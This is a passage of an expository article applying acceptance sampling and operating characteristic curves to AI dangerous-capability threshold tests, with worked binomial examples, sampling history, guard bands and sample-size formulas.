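# Acceptance Sampling and Operating Characteristic Curves for AI Capability Threshold Tests

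## Background: judging a batch from a sample, and a model from a test

Acceptance sampling is a statistical method for deciding whether to accept a batch of goods. An inspector tests a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defective items found. Engineers in the Bell telephone system developed the method in the 1920s, the US armed forces adopted it for purchasing during the Second World War, and manufacturers still use it. Since the inspector sees only part of the batch, they may reject a good batch or accept a bad one. The method's central tool, the operating characteristic (OC) curve, gives the probability that a batch will pass at each level of true quality.

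Developers of advanced AI models make a similar decision. They choose a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, and set the level at which they will add safeguards. Then they test the model on a set of tasks and use the number it solves to decide whether it has reached that level. Because the tasks are a sample, the test also has an OC curve, and anyone who knows the decision rule can calculate how often the test would miss a model that has reached the level or flag one that has not.

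### Why inspectors sample

*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses bullets as an example. Firing every bullet would leave none to ship, but if none were tested, an army might discover the duds in battle. The case for sampling is clearest when testing destroys the item, but NIST also lists cases where inspecting everything may cost too much or take too long.

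Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, the Bell engineers who gave acceptance sampling its first full form, were mainly concerned with cost. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) pointed out that a factory usually inspects a part several times before the product is finished, and that checking every piece at one of those stages may add more to the product's cost than to its value. They mentioned destructive testing as a special case, but their own procedure could not have handled it, because it required inspecting every piece in any batch that failed the sample, which is possible for telephone parts but would use up a whole batch of bullets.

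Dodge and Romig wrote that a factory that samples has already agreed that some defective pieces may get through, and that if every piece must conform, the inspector has to look at every piece. Accepting some defects is not always tolerable. Richter and Lorber noted in a 1994 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses that the aircraft industry kept to 100% inspection for safety reasons. An AI evaluator cannot inspect everything, because nobody can run a model on every task that an attacker might set it.

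NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is meant to decide what to do with a batch, not to estimate its quality. Two bad items in a sample of twenty give a poor estimate of the batch's quality, but a rule for accepting or rejecting the batch based on that count can still have error rates that its users know in advance and find acceptable.

### Lots, defectives, n and c

The batch is called a *lot*. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, defined it as a collection of pieces from a common source that a producer offers as a group, at one time, for inspection and acceptance. They wanted the pieces in a lot to be made under essentially the same conditions. If half a lot came from a good machine and half from a bad one, a single figure for its quality would describe neither half. A piece that does not meet the specification is *defective*. Their example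 was a lot of 1,000 lamps, 10 of them dimmer than the specified minimum, which makes the lot 1% defective.

A worse lot of 1,000 lamps has 100 that are too dim, so it is 10% defective. The inspector, who does not know this, draws 20 lamps at random and accepts the lot if at most 2 of them are too dim. Her *sample size*, n, is 20. Her *acceptance number*, c, is the largest number of defectives the sample can contain for the lot to pass, which is 2. The pair (n, c) is the *sampling plan*, here (20, 2).

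How often does this lot pass? Suppose that each lamp she draws has the same probability p of being defective, whatever the other lamps turn out to be. The number of defectives in the sample then follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in a run of coin tosses, and

P(accept) = Σ C(n, d) · p^d · (1 − p)^(n − d), summed over d = 0, 1, …, c,

where d is the number of defectives in the sample and C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose which d of the n items they are. With p = 0.10, the chances of finding zero, one and two dim lamps are 0.122, 0.270 and 0.285. They add up to 0.677 (own arithmetic, like the other results below that carry no source). The lot passes about two times in three. A lot with 30% dim lamps would pass the same plan only 3.5% of the time.

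Draws from a real lot are not strictly independent, because each dim lamp the inspector takes out leaves fewer behind. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this exactly. With 20 lamps out of 1,000 the correction hardly matters, and the exact figure is also 67.7%. It matters more when the sample is a larger share of the lot. Dodge and Romig's worked example of 1929 had lots of 1,000 pieces, a normal quality of 1% defective, and a consumer who wanted at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot that was 5% defective. They read a plan of n = 130 and c = 3 off their charts. A 5% defective lot has a 10.6% chance of passing that plan by the binomial formula and a 9.0% chance by the exact one. Dodge and Romig used the exact distribution for the consumer's protection against a particular lot and the binomial for the long run of a steady production process. The binomial is the natural starting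 point for a test of an AI model, because the tasks come from a population with no fixed size to deplete.

Both calculations depend on a random sample. In 1941, Dodge and Romig described how to get one by numbering the pieces, putting matching chips in a bowl, mixing them thoroughly and drawing. If an inspector instead takes the twenty lamps on top of the crate, the calculations no longer apply.

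### From the Bell tables to the civilian standards

Western Electric, which made equipment for the telephone company AT&T, was already using some form of sampling inspection early in the twentieth century, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*. Dodge began to ask there how many samples an inspector needed, and Romig joined him. Their 1941 paper dates their first concept, protection against accepting an individual bad lot, to 1924, and their second, a limit on the average quality of everything that leaves inspection, to 1927. This Bell work came well before the Second World War, so NIST cannot be quite right in crediting the first use of acceptance sampling to the US military, for testing bullets. The 1929 paper made the theory public, and the 1941 paper supplied full sets of tables so that an inspector could look up a plan without doing the mathematics. Dodge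 thought this ease of use mattered a good deal, and summed up his experience as "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!", according to *Harold F. Dodge*, published by the American Society for Quality (ASQ).

Other companies were slow to follow. By 1937 only a dozen or so mass-production industries routinely used statistical quality control, and this changed only with the war. Until then, government inspectors had checked every military item and sent back the bad ones (Richter and Lorber, 1994, *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices*). In 1942 the Army introduced sampling tables that Dodge had helped write. The quality of deliveries improved, and the government needed far fewer inspectors.

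By the end of the war the Army Service Forces had their own tables, the Navy had been working on others, and the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University had produced a body of theory. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes how this work was combined in 1950 into a single military standard, MIL-STD-105A. *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024) dates revisions B, C and D to 1958, 1961 and 1963. The last revision, 105E, is the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). Its plans start from an acceptable quality level, the percentage defective that a plan should accept most of the time. On the first page the Department warned that "accept" referred only to the contractor's use of the sampling plans and did not commit the government to take any product. Similarly, a verdict of "not crossed" on an AI model records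 the result of one rule and leaves open whether anyone should release the model.

The Pentagon cancelled the standard on 27 February 1995, as Richter and Lorber had recommended the year before. They argued that the standard reflected production methods fifty years old, and that the best manufacturers now prevented defects by controlling the process. They also objected that a plan that passed a lot with three defectives and failed it with four gave Congress and the public the impression that the Pentagon was willing to pay for defective goods. In 1987 the Office of the Secretary of Defense had ordered acceptable quality levels removed from military specifications and allowed only plans that accept on zero defectives. With little guidance on how to use such plans, contractors and government staff fell back on costly 100% inspection. The people who ran the system found it very hard to defend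 an acceptance number above zero in public, whatever the probabilities behind it, and an AI developer who proposes to pass a model that has solved two dangerous tasks can expect similar difficulty.

The tables remained in use under civilian names. On the day of the cancellation, the Department of Defense adopted the American standard Z1.4, according to EverySpec's *ASQC-Z1.4, Adoption Notice* (1995). NIST dates the American National Standards Institute's adoption of the military tables to 1971, though Richter and Lorber give 1981 for the edition it issued jointly with the quality-control society. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed in 1974 with ISO 2859. The standards organisation ASTM added its own version in 2005, and Edward Schilling, an authority on the subject, told ASTM International (2005) that the methodology and tables in the ASTM version were "a direct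 copy of MIL-STD-105E". The American and international versions now differ slightly because ISO changed some of the acceptance numbers in 1999. The 2003 edition of Z1.4, which ASQ reissued in 2018, is still current in the United States, and ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the third edition of the international counterpart.

### A capability threshold as an acceptance decision

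A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are required. Developers generally describe this level in words, for instance that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help, so evaluators have to turn the description into something they can count. They write or collect tasks that represent the capability, and decide what tools the model may use and how long it may work. The model attempts the tasks, and a person or a program grades each attempt as solved or not. If the model solves at least a set number, called the *cut score*, the evaluators declare the threshold crossed.

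Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 30% of the hacking tasks of a certain kind. Its evaluators draw 20 such tasks and declare the threshold crossed if the model solves 3 or more. This is the lamp inspector's plan again, with n = 20 and c = 2. A model that would solve 30% of all such tasks has a 3.5% chance of getting the verdict "not crossed". One that would solve only 10% has a 32.3% chance of getting the verdict "crossed". The cut score, 3 out of 20, is a rate of 15%, half the threshold rate. Setting it that low means the test rarely misses a model that has reached the threshold, but it also produces many false alarms. A test like this one, in which evaluators treat a low score as showing that a model has *not* reached the threshold, is a *rule-out evaluation*.

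| In a factory | In a capability test |
|---|---|
| Lot | The population of tasks from which the test tasks come |
| Inspected item | One attempt at one task |
| Defective item | Solved task |
| Percentage defective, p | Share of such tasks that the model would solve |
| Sample size, n | Number of tasks in the test |
| Acceptance number, c | Largest number of solved tasks that still gives "not crossed" (the cut score minus one) |
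| Accept | Declare "not crossed" |
| Reject | Declare "crossed" |
| Consumer | The public or a regulator |
| Producer | The developer |
| Consumer's risk | Risk of a missed crossing |
| Producer's risk | Risk of a false alarm |

Here, a model's success at a task takes the place of a defect because it demonstrates dangerous skill. The mathematics needs only two outcomes, one of which counts towards rejection. The item doesn't have to be an object either. In 105E, the Department of Defense allowed the unit of product to be an operation, and it listed maintenance work, records and administrative procedures among the things its plans could cover.

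Dodge and Romig used "consumer" broadly, for whoever receives the product after inspection, which could be the next department in the same factory. They also assumed that the consumer had agreed to the size of the risk. NIST, describing the military standard, likewise expects the producer and consumer to agree on the quality level before inspection begins. But a developer that writes its own threshold and runs its own test sets the consumer's risk on the public's behalf, often without stating how large it is.

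The analogy between inspecting a batch and testing a model is loose in two places. First, the tasks in an AI test are only a means of finding out about the model, and nobody ships them. Second, when a batch of lamps failed Dodge and Romig's sample, the inspector checked the rest and replaced the defective ones, so rejection repaired the batch itself. An AI test has no remaining tasks to sort, and the remedy, whether tighter access or a delayed release, applies to the model or to the people who may use it.

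The analogy is also loose for p, the percentage defective in a lot or the share of tasks a model solves. A warehouse lot of lamps has a percentage defective whether or not anyone inspects it. A lamp's brightness depends on the voltage, but the specification can fix the voltage, and the customer will use much the same one. The share of tasks a model solves depends on both the model and the test set-up, which includes the instructions, the software tools, the time limit and the number of tries. Someone who gets hold of the model after the test may give it better tools than the evaluators did, so a verdict of "not crossed" can be correct for the set-up in the test and wrong for the one that matters. Dodge and Romig also assumed an inspector who never overlooks a defect. That is a reasonable simplification for a gauge and a machined part, but much less reasonable for a grader who has to judge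 whether a long and partly successful attempt at a cyberattack counts as solving the task.

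## The operating characteristic curve: how it is computed and read

The two acceptance probabilities for the lamp inspector's plan, 67.7% for a lot with 10% dim lamps and 3.5% for a lot with 30%, are points on the plan's operating characteristic curve. Repeating the calculation for every percentage of dim lamps from 0 to 100 gives the whole curve. The curve, written L(p), is the same binomial sum with n and c fixed and p varying.

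The horizontal axis shows the true fraction defective, p, which the inspector does not know. The vertical axis shows L(p), the probability that a lot with that fraction defective passes. Engineers at Bell called these "probability of acceptance curves". According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, Colonel H. H. Zornig, director of the Ballistic Research Laboratories in Maryland, suggested the name "operating characteristic curve" just before the Second World War.

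### Computing the curve

The worked example in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* is a plan with n = 52 and c = 3. If 5% of a lot is defective, the chance that all 52 sampled items are good is 0.95^52, or 0.0694. The chance of finding d defectives is the chance of finding d − 1 multiplied by (n − d + 1)/d and by p/(1 − p), where p is the defect rate. The chance of exactly one defective is therefore 0.0694 × 52 × 0.05/0.95, or 0.190. The same step gives 0.255 for two and 0.224 for three. The four probabilities add up to 0.738 (NIST prints 0.739), so the lot passes about three times in four.

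At 1% defective the four terms are 0.593, 0.311, 0.080 and 0.014, and the lot passes 99.8% of the time. At 10% they are 0.004, 0.024, 0.068 and 0.127, and it passes 22.3% of the time.

| True percentage defective | Probability of accepting, L(p) | Probability of rejecting, 1 − L(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 3% | 0.930 | 0.070 |
| 5% | 0.738 | 0.262 |
| 7% | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| 10% | 0.223 | 0.777 |
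| 12% | 0.115 | 0.885 |

Each row applies only to lots of that quality. If a supplier sent a long run of lots that were all 5% defective, the inspector would accept about 74% of them. The plan has no single overall acceptance rate, because the rate depends on the quality of the lots the supplier sends.

For AI rules it is easier to plot the last column, 1 − L(p). This *crossing curve* gives the probability that the evaluators declare the threshold crossed for a model that would solve a fraction p of such tasks. It rises from 0 for a model that can solve none of them to 1 for a model that can solve all of them. Statisticians call it the power function of the test.

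### The ideal curve is a step

Suppose a buyer will tolerate lots up to 5% defective. The ideal curve would stay at 1 up to 5% and then drop straight to 0. The online textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the plan that achieves this, in which the buyer inspects every item, so that n equals the lot size, and sets c to the tolerated number of defectives. For a lot of 1,000, the buyer would inspect all 1,000 items and accept the lot if at most 50 are defective.

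Even then the inspector must make no mistakes. Suppose she overlooks each defective item with probability 0.1, and the lot has 52 defectives, two more than the limit. She will find about 47 of them, and the lot will pass 97% of the time. In AI testing the inspector is often another language model that grades the answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reports experiments in which such a judge correctly flagged 95% of the true cases while its rate of false flags increased in steps. The paper's statistical correction kept the rate of wrongly certified models below 5% throughout, but the test became less able to certify safe models as false flags increased. Past a certain point the judge's errors outweighed the benefit of a large sample.

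Since evaluators cannot run every possible task, all they can do is make the curve steeper, or move it.

### What n and c do

A larger sample makes the curve steeper. In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US defence testers, Truett (2013) considers a system that should fail at most 10% of the time and that the buyer would certainly refuse at 20%. With 50 trials and up to 7 failures allowed, a system with a 10% failure rate fails the test 12% of the time, and one with a 20% failure rate passes 19% of the time. With four times as many trials and allowed failures (200 and 28), these error rates fall to about 3% and 2%.

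Raising c along with n matters because if evaluators add trials but keep c fixed, the curve gets steeper but also shifts left, since a larger sample contains more failures at any given quality. A developer that expanded a test from 20 tasks to 50 but still declared a crossing at 3 solved would make the rule much stricter, perhaps unintentionally.

Changing c alone moves the curve sideways. With c = 6 in place of 7, Truett's 50-trial plan passes the 20% system only 10% of the time, but it fails the 10% system 23% of the time. This table shows the same trade-off in a 20-task test, giving the probability that the evaluators declare a crossing for four cut scores and four true success rates.

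| Cut score | Model at 10% | Model at 20% | Model at 30% | Model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 32% | 79% | 96% | over 99% |
| 4 of 20 | 13% | 59% | 89% | 98% |
| 5 of 20 | 4% | 37% | 76% | 95% |
| 6 of 20 | 1% | 20% | 58% | 87% |

Each row gives the values of one crossing curve at four points. Raising the cut score lowers every value in the row, for harmless and dangerous models alike. Examiners face the same problem. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie write that moving a cut score to reduce one kind of error necessarily increases the other, and that which error is worse is a question of values. In some cases the answer is easy. They give the example of a licensing test for airline pilots, where passing someone who deserves to fail clearly does more harm.

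### Why a fixed percentage protects unequally

Inspecting a fixed share of every lot, such as 10%, gives less protection when lots are small. Factories commonly inspected this way before the sampling tables spread, believing that it gave constant protection. *Statistical Quality Control* calculates how often a lot that is 4% defective passes when the inspector samples 10% of it and accepts only if the sample has no defectives. A lot of 50 passes 81% of the time, a lot of 100 passes 65% of the time, a lot of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time.

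Protection depends on the absolute size of the sample. As in the lamp example, lot size matters only when the sample is a large part of the lot.

A developer could repeat the old mistake by running the same percentage of tasks from collections of different sizes. Suppose it has 50 biology tasks and 1,000 hacking tasks, and runs a tenth of each. A model that would solve 4% of the tasks in each field has an 82% chance of solving none of the 5 biology tasks and a 2% chance of solving none of the 100 hacking tasks.

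### The 50% point

The *indifference quality* is the quality engineer's term for the defect rate at which the two verdicts are equally likely. For the plan with n = 52 and c = 3, it is almost exactly 7%. A good approximation for any plan is (c + 2/3)/(n + 1/3), which lies between c/n and (c + 1)/n. The 50% point is therefore just below the cut score, expressed as a rate, regardless of where the threshold is.

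So if evaluators set the cut score equal to the threshold, the 50% point also falls at the threshold. In the hacking example, where the threshold is 30%, suppose the rule now declares a crossing only if the model solves at least 30% of the tasks in the test. A model exactly at the threshold will score 30% on average, but its score will vary from test to test and fall short of the cut in roughly half of them.

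The approximate formula makes the role of n plain. Write T for the threshold and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. Then

1 − L(p) ≈ Φ( √n · (p − T) / √(p(1 − p)) ).

At p = T, the expression in the brackets is zero for any n, and Φ(0) is one half. The exact binomial figures are a little higher. For a 30% threshold, the evaluators detect the model 58% of the time with 20 tasks, 55% with 50, 54% with 100 and 51% with 1,000. The excess over half comes mostly from ties, which count as crossings. With 20 tasks, the model scores exactly 6 about 19% of the time. If the rule required *more* than 6, the evaluators would detect the model only 39% of the time.

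Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved the same result for factories. They studied an index of how comfortably a production process keeps within its specification limits, which buyers often require to be at least 1.33. Under standard conditions, a process whose true index equals the requirement passes with a probability that tends to 0.5 as the sample grows. A larger sample narrows the band of true values around the requirement in which the verdict depends largely on chance. The width of that band shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it requires four times the data. For the 30% threshold, a model must lie roughly 13 percentage points from the threshold for evaluators to reach the right verdict nine times in ten with 20 tasks, 6 points with 100 tasks, and 2 points with 1,000.

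Few models sit exactly at the threshold, but the rule can also miss models somewhat above it. In the table above, the rule with a cut of 6 out of 20 gives the verdict "not crossed" 13% of the time for a model at 40%, a third above the threshold. If a developer tests each new version as capability grows in small steps, the first version past the threshold will probably be only just past it, where the rule is most likely to miss the crossing.

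The Copenhagen report *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, from the 1960s, shows a sound use for the 50% point, the quality at which a lot has an even chance of being accepted. One family of its plans sets this point between the quality of good lots and that of bad ones, and the risks of rejecting a good lot and accepting a bad one both go to zero as the lots and samples get larger. A capability test with its cutoff at the threshold puts the 50% point on the very level it is supposed to catch, so a model at that level passes about half the time no matter how much it is tested.

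The remedy is to set the cut below the threshold by a distance that metrologists call a *guard band*. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies one to an AI classifier. In 55.8% of cases, a classifier guessing at random would name a class that was no longer present. The evaluation set its ceiling for this error at half that rate, 27.9%. The paper acknowledges that its other criterion, which compares an estimate directly with the limit, has no such margin.

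A guard band causes false alarms. With the cut of 3 out of 20, the evaluators flag a model at 29% almost as often as one at 30%, about 96% of the time. Truett points out that if a developer names a single level and wants every model at or above it flagged and every model below it cleared, the two error rates at that level add up to one. He gives an example of how this can fail good products, in which the requirement is at most 10% failures and the test allows 2 failures in 50. A system that fails only 5% of the time has just a 54% chance of passing. He recommends naming two levels, one that should pass and one that should fail.

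*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers studies of how much a model helps people do harm, argues that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm and recommends at least 95% power at the smallest effect of safety concern. A rule with its cutoff at the threshold has about half that power.

### Not an ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has a similar name, which comes from wartime radar, and uses some of the same numbers. It plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the cut score varies. In the 20-task table, the columns for a harmless model at 10% and a dangerous one at 30% give four points on an ROC curve. Going down the rows, the false alarm and detection rates are 32% and 96%, 13% and 89%, 4% and 76%, and 1% and 58%.

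An operating characteristic curve holds the cut score fixed and varies the true capability. An ROC curve shows how well a test separates two given groups, which helps someone who has not yet chosen a cut score, but it has no axis for capability. For example, the ROC curve for models with true capabilities of 10% and 30% gives no information about a model at 20%, which a cut score of 4 would flag 59% of the time.

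### Not a confidence interval

The operating characteristic curve is the same before and after the test, whatever the score, whereas a confidence interval is calculated from the score. If a model solves 2 of 20 tasks, the usual exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. If it solves none, the interval runs from 0% to 16.8%.

Jiang and Yang point out that factory engineers have long put confidence bounds around their index. These bounds give guarantees about the unknown true value, but they do not show how often a rule such as "approve if the estimate is at least 1.33" leads to the wrong decision.

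A decision rule can still use a confidence interval, and the rule then has its own operating characteristic curve. Suppose evaluators declare a threshold of 30% crossed unless a one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate lies below 30%. If the model solves 2 of 20 tasks, the bound is 28.3%, so they declare the threshold not crossed. If it solves 3, the bound is above 30%. With 20 tasks, this rule is therefore the plan with n = 20 and c = 2 again, and it misses a model with a true success rate of 30% in 3.5% of tests.

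### Not the probability that this model has crossed

That 3.5% is the share of models at 30% that the test would clear. It is easily misread as the chance that a cleared model is at 30%. Calculating that chance also requires a *prior*, the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous.

Suppose for simplicity that every model has a success rate of either 10% or 30%, and that the evaluators declare a crossing at 3 or more successes out of 20. The table shows the posterior probability that the model's rate is 30%, for three priors.

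| Probability of being at 30%, before the test | After the verdict "not crossed" | After exactly 2 solved | After none solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 8.9% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 32% | 47% | 5.6% |

The figure of 5.0% comes from Bayes' theorem, as 0.5 × 0.0355 divided by the sum of 0.5 × 0.0355 and 0.5 × 0.677. The rule and its curve are the same in every row, but the probability that the model is dangerous after the same verdict ranges from a third of one percent to almost a third. That probability also depends on the score, which is not part of the verdict.

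A real model's success rate can be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so the prior has to be a distribution over that range. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) use a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After y defectives (here, solved tasks) in a sample of n, the updated distribution is also beta, with parameters a + y and b + n − y. If every success rate were equally likely beforehand (a = b = 1), a model that solved 2 of 20 tasks would have a 2.7% chance of having a true success rate of 30% or above.

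Göb and colleagues regard the two kinds of probability as complementary. Risks at a stated true quality help in designing a plan, because producer and consumer know which qualities worry them before anyone draws a sample. An inspector who has a count of defectives but doesn't know the true quality can't use those risks and needs the other kind of probability. The two can differ greatly. For lots of 1,200 and a tolerated level of 15% defective, the international standard prescribes a sample of 80 and accepts up to 21 defectives, or 26% of the sample. With no prior information, Göb and colleagues found it practically certain that a lot accepted at that limit was worse than the tolerated level.

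According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model should be deployed only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from an unsafe release. A regulator who thought an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay would need those odds to be 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds start out even in the two-level example, only a model that solved none of the 20 tasks would meet that standard, although the evaluators would also declare "not crossed" for a model that solved one or two.

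## Two risk points and how they fix a plan

Truett advised naming one level that should pass and one that should fail. Quality engineers do the same when they choose a sampling plan, and they attach a tolerable probability of error to each level. This gives them two points on the OC curve, and they then look for the n and c whose curve satisfies both.

### The producer's point and the consumer's point

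The military standard's *acceptable quality level* (AQL) is the quality that a plan should accept most of the time, and the *producer's risk* is the probability that the plan rejects a lot of exactly that quality. The *lot tolerance percent defective* (LTPD) is the percentage defective that a plan should accept only rarely, and the *consumer's risk* is the probability that the plan accepts a lot of exactly that quality. ASQ credits the two risks and the LTPD to Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories. Other writers call the LTPD the limiting quality or the rejectable quality level.

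Each risk is defined at a single quality level, but it also caps the chance of error beyond that level. The chance of rejection falls as quality improves past the AQL, and the chance of acceptance falls as quality worsens past the LTPD. Between the two levels is the *indifference zone*, where the plan limits neither error.

The producer's risk is customarily set at 5% and the consumer's at 10%, but the mathematics does not favour any particular values. *Attribute Sampling Plans* attributes the customary values to experience with such plans and suggests smaller ones where a particular mistake would have serious consequences. Truett would ideally set the producer's risk at 5% and never above 10%, but reports that many US defence tests set it as high as 20% because of budgets and schedules.

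In an AI test, the LTPD becomes the capability threshold, and the plan limits the chance of missing a model that has reached it. The AQL becomes a lower success rate, at which the plan limits the chance of a false alarm.

### Searching for n and c

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at solving 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. It wants to miss a model at 50% no more than 5% of the time. It also wants to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time for a model at 40%. If X is the number of tasks solved and k is the cut score (so c = k − 1), the two conditions are

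P(X ≥ k) ≤ 0.05 when p = 0.40,

P(X ≤ k − 1) ≤ 0.05 when p = 0.50.

Both probabilities are the binomial sums used for the lamps. NIST writes them as two equations and notes that these have no simple, direct solution. Inspectors once looked up the answer in tables, such as those in Grubbs (1949), *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*. A computer can now search for it by finding, for each n, the highest cut score that keeps missed crossings at or below 5%, then checking the false alarms.

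| Tasks, n | Highest cut score that meets the 5% limit on missed crossings | Missed crossings at 50% | False alarms at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 3.2% | 66% |
| 100 | 42 | 4.4% | 38% |
| 200 | 88 | 3.8% | 14% |
| 268 | 121 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

All four plans meet the consumer's condition, so that condition alone does not determine a plan. *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a US Atomic Energy Commission standard for reactor parts from the Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory, told the buyer to look for an OC curve through the specified LTPD and consumer's risk. It warned that several curves might qualify and told the user to check the supplier's risk on the chosen curve. Dodge and Romig had instead chosen the plan that protected the consumer with the least inspection.

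The smallest test that meets both conditions has 268 tasks and a cut score of 121, or 45.1% of the tasks. Scores are whole numbers, so the two error rates rarely equal their limits exactly, and a slightly larger test can be worse than a smaller one. For example, with 269 tasks, no cut score meets both limits.

This count assumes that the tasks are independent. Correlated tasks would raise it, while a sequential version of the same design, which can stop early, would lower the average number of tasks needed.

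### The normal approximation

A formula gives nearly the same answer without a search and makes it easier to see what determines the number of tasks needed. For large n, the share of tasks a model solves is roughly normally distributed across tests, with mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Let p₁ be the level to clear and p₂ the threshold. Let z₁ be the standard normal value whose upper-tail probability equals the false-alarm risk, and z₂ the corresponding value for the missed-crossing risk. For a risk of 5%, z is 1.645.

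The cut score, as a rate, has to be z₁ standard deviations above p₁ and z₂ standard deviations below p₂:

cut = p₁ + z₁ √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n) = p₂ − z₂ √(p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

Solving for n gives

n = [ (z₁ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z₂ √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁) ]².

For 40% against 50%, the square roots are 0.490 and 0.500. Multiplying each by 1.645 and adding the results gives 1.628. Dividing by the gap of 0.10 gives 16.28, and squaring that gives about 265 tasks. Putting n back into the first equation gives a cut of 0.40 + 1.645 × 0.490/16.28, or 45.0%.

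NIST gives the same formula for n in its handbook page on testing a proportion, and recommends adding 1 divided by the gap because counts are whole numbers. Here that would add 10 tasks, more than the exact search requires. Without the correction, a test of 265 tasks with a cut of 120 has a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a missed-crossing rate of 5.5%. The difference is trivial for planning, but anyone who publishes a 5% limit should check the final plan with the binomial sums.

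The cut score is 5 percentage points below the threshold. The size of this gap, called the guard band, is 1.645 × 0.5/√n and follows from the second point alone. The developer in this example therefore declares the 50% threshold crossed when the model has solved only 45% of the tasks. Readers who expect the two numbers to match may think this is an error, so a developer that adopts such a rule will probably need to explain it.

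### The width of the zone sets the cost

If the developer keeps the threshold and both risks but only needs to clear a model at 30%, the test can be much shorter. The square root for 30% is 0.458 and the gap is 0.20, so the formula gives about 62 tasks with a cut near 40%. The exact search gives a cut of 27 and 67 tasks, a quarter of the 268 needed for the narrower gap.

| Level to clear, against a threshold of 50% | Tasks, by the formula | Cut score |
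|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 33% |
| 30% | 62 | 40% |
| 40% | 265 | 45% |
| 45% | 1,077 | 47.5% |

The gap is squared in the formula's denominator, so halving it requires roughly four times as many tasks. The number of tasks depends much less on the risks. Distinguishing 40% from 50% with a false-alarm risk of 5% takes about 209 tasks for a missed-crossing risk of 10%, 265 for 5%, 388 for 1% and 553 for 0.1%. Reducing the chance of missing a dangerous model a hundredfold therefore takes less than three times as many tasks.

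In Truett's examples, a tester who wants to pass a system that fails 10% of the time and reject one that fails 20% of the time, with a 10% risk of error in each case, needs 86 trials and may allow 12 failures. Cutting both risks to 5% raises the number of trials to 139. Keeping both risks at 10% but lowering the unacceptable failure rate from 20% to 15% raises it to 288.

An evaluator limited to 67 tasks can still protect against missed crossings, but the zone between the two risk points gets wider, and verdicts on models in that zone are unreliable. With a cut of 27 out of 67, a model with a true success rate of 40% gets the verdict "crossed" 53% of the time.

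The choice of tasks also affects the gap. Truett's levels are failure rates of the system being bought, which a tester cannot change. Success rates in an AI test depend on the tasks, so evaluators can look for ones that a dangerous model usually solves and a harmless one usually fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an invented example of an attack campaign that draws out harmful behaviour 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from a safe one. Three failed campaigns in a row would divide the odds that the model is dangerous by 729. If the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against a safe model, five failures in a row would be weaker evidence than a single failure in the first case. Very easy and very hard tasks have the same weakness because they add to n but do little to separate the two kinds of model.

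### Plans for continuous scores

So far each item has counted as defective or not. Often the inspector has a measurement of each item, such as a lamp's brightness in lumens, and counting the lamps below the minimum discards most of that information. A *variables plan* uses the measurements. The inspector accepts the lot if the average brightness is enough standard deviations above the minimum.

Measuring each lamp's brightness instead of counting defectives can greatly reduce the sample size. For a producer's risk of 5% at 1% defective and a consumer's risk of 10% at 5% defective, *Attribute Sampling Plans* uses a sample of 134 and allows 3 defectives. If brightness is normally distributed, a variables plan with the same two points needs about 19 lamps when the standard deviation is known and about 54 when the inspector has to estimate it from the sample. The variables plan needs fewer lamps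 because it uses how far each lamp is from the minimum brightness, while a count records only whether the lamp passes.

A variables plan needs a stronger assumption, that the measurements follow a normal curve. With 19 lamps, the inspector is unlikely to see any of the worst ones, and infers how many there are from the average and the shape of the curve. Suppose that 95% of a lot is excellent and the other 5% came from a broken machine and does not light. A sample of 19 has a 38% chance of including none of the dead lamps, in which case the inspector would accept the lot. The true consumer's risk is therefore at least 38%, not the plan's stated 10%. The Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory standard therefore allowed variables plans only where the measurements were independent and normally distributed, and required statistical evidence where either was in doubt. It also let a supplier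 use the smaller known-variability plans only after showing that the variation within its lots stayed stable.

For an AI test, the natural continuous score is the share of a long task that the model completes, such as the number of steps it gets through in a simulated attack on a company network. If the threshold is a mean score, the crossing curve is

P(crossed) ≈ Φ( √n · (μ − k) / σ ),

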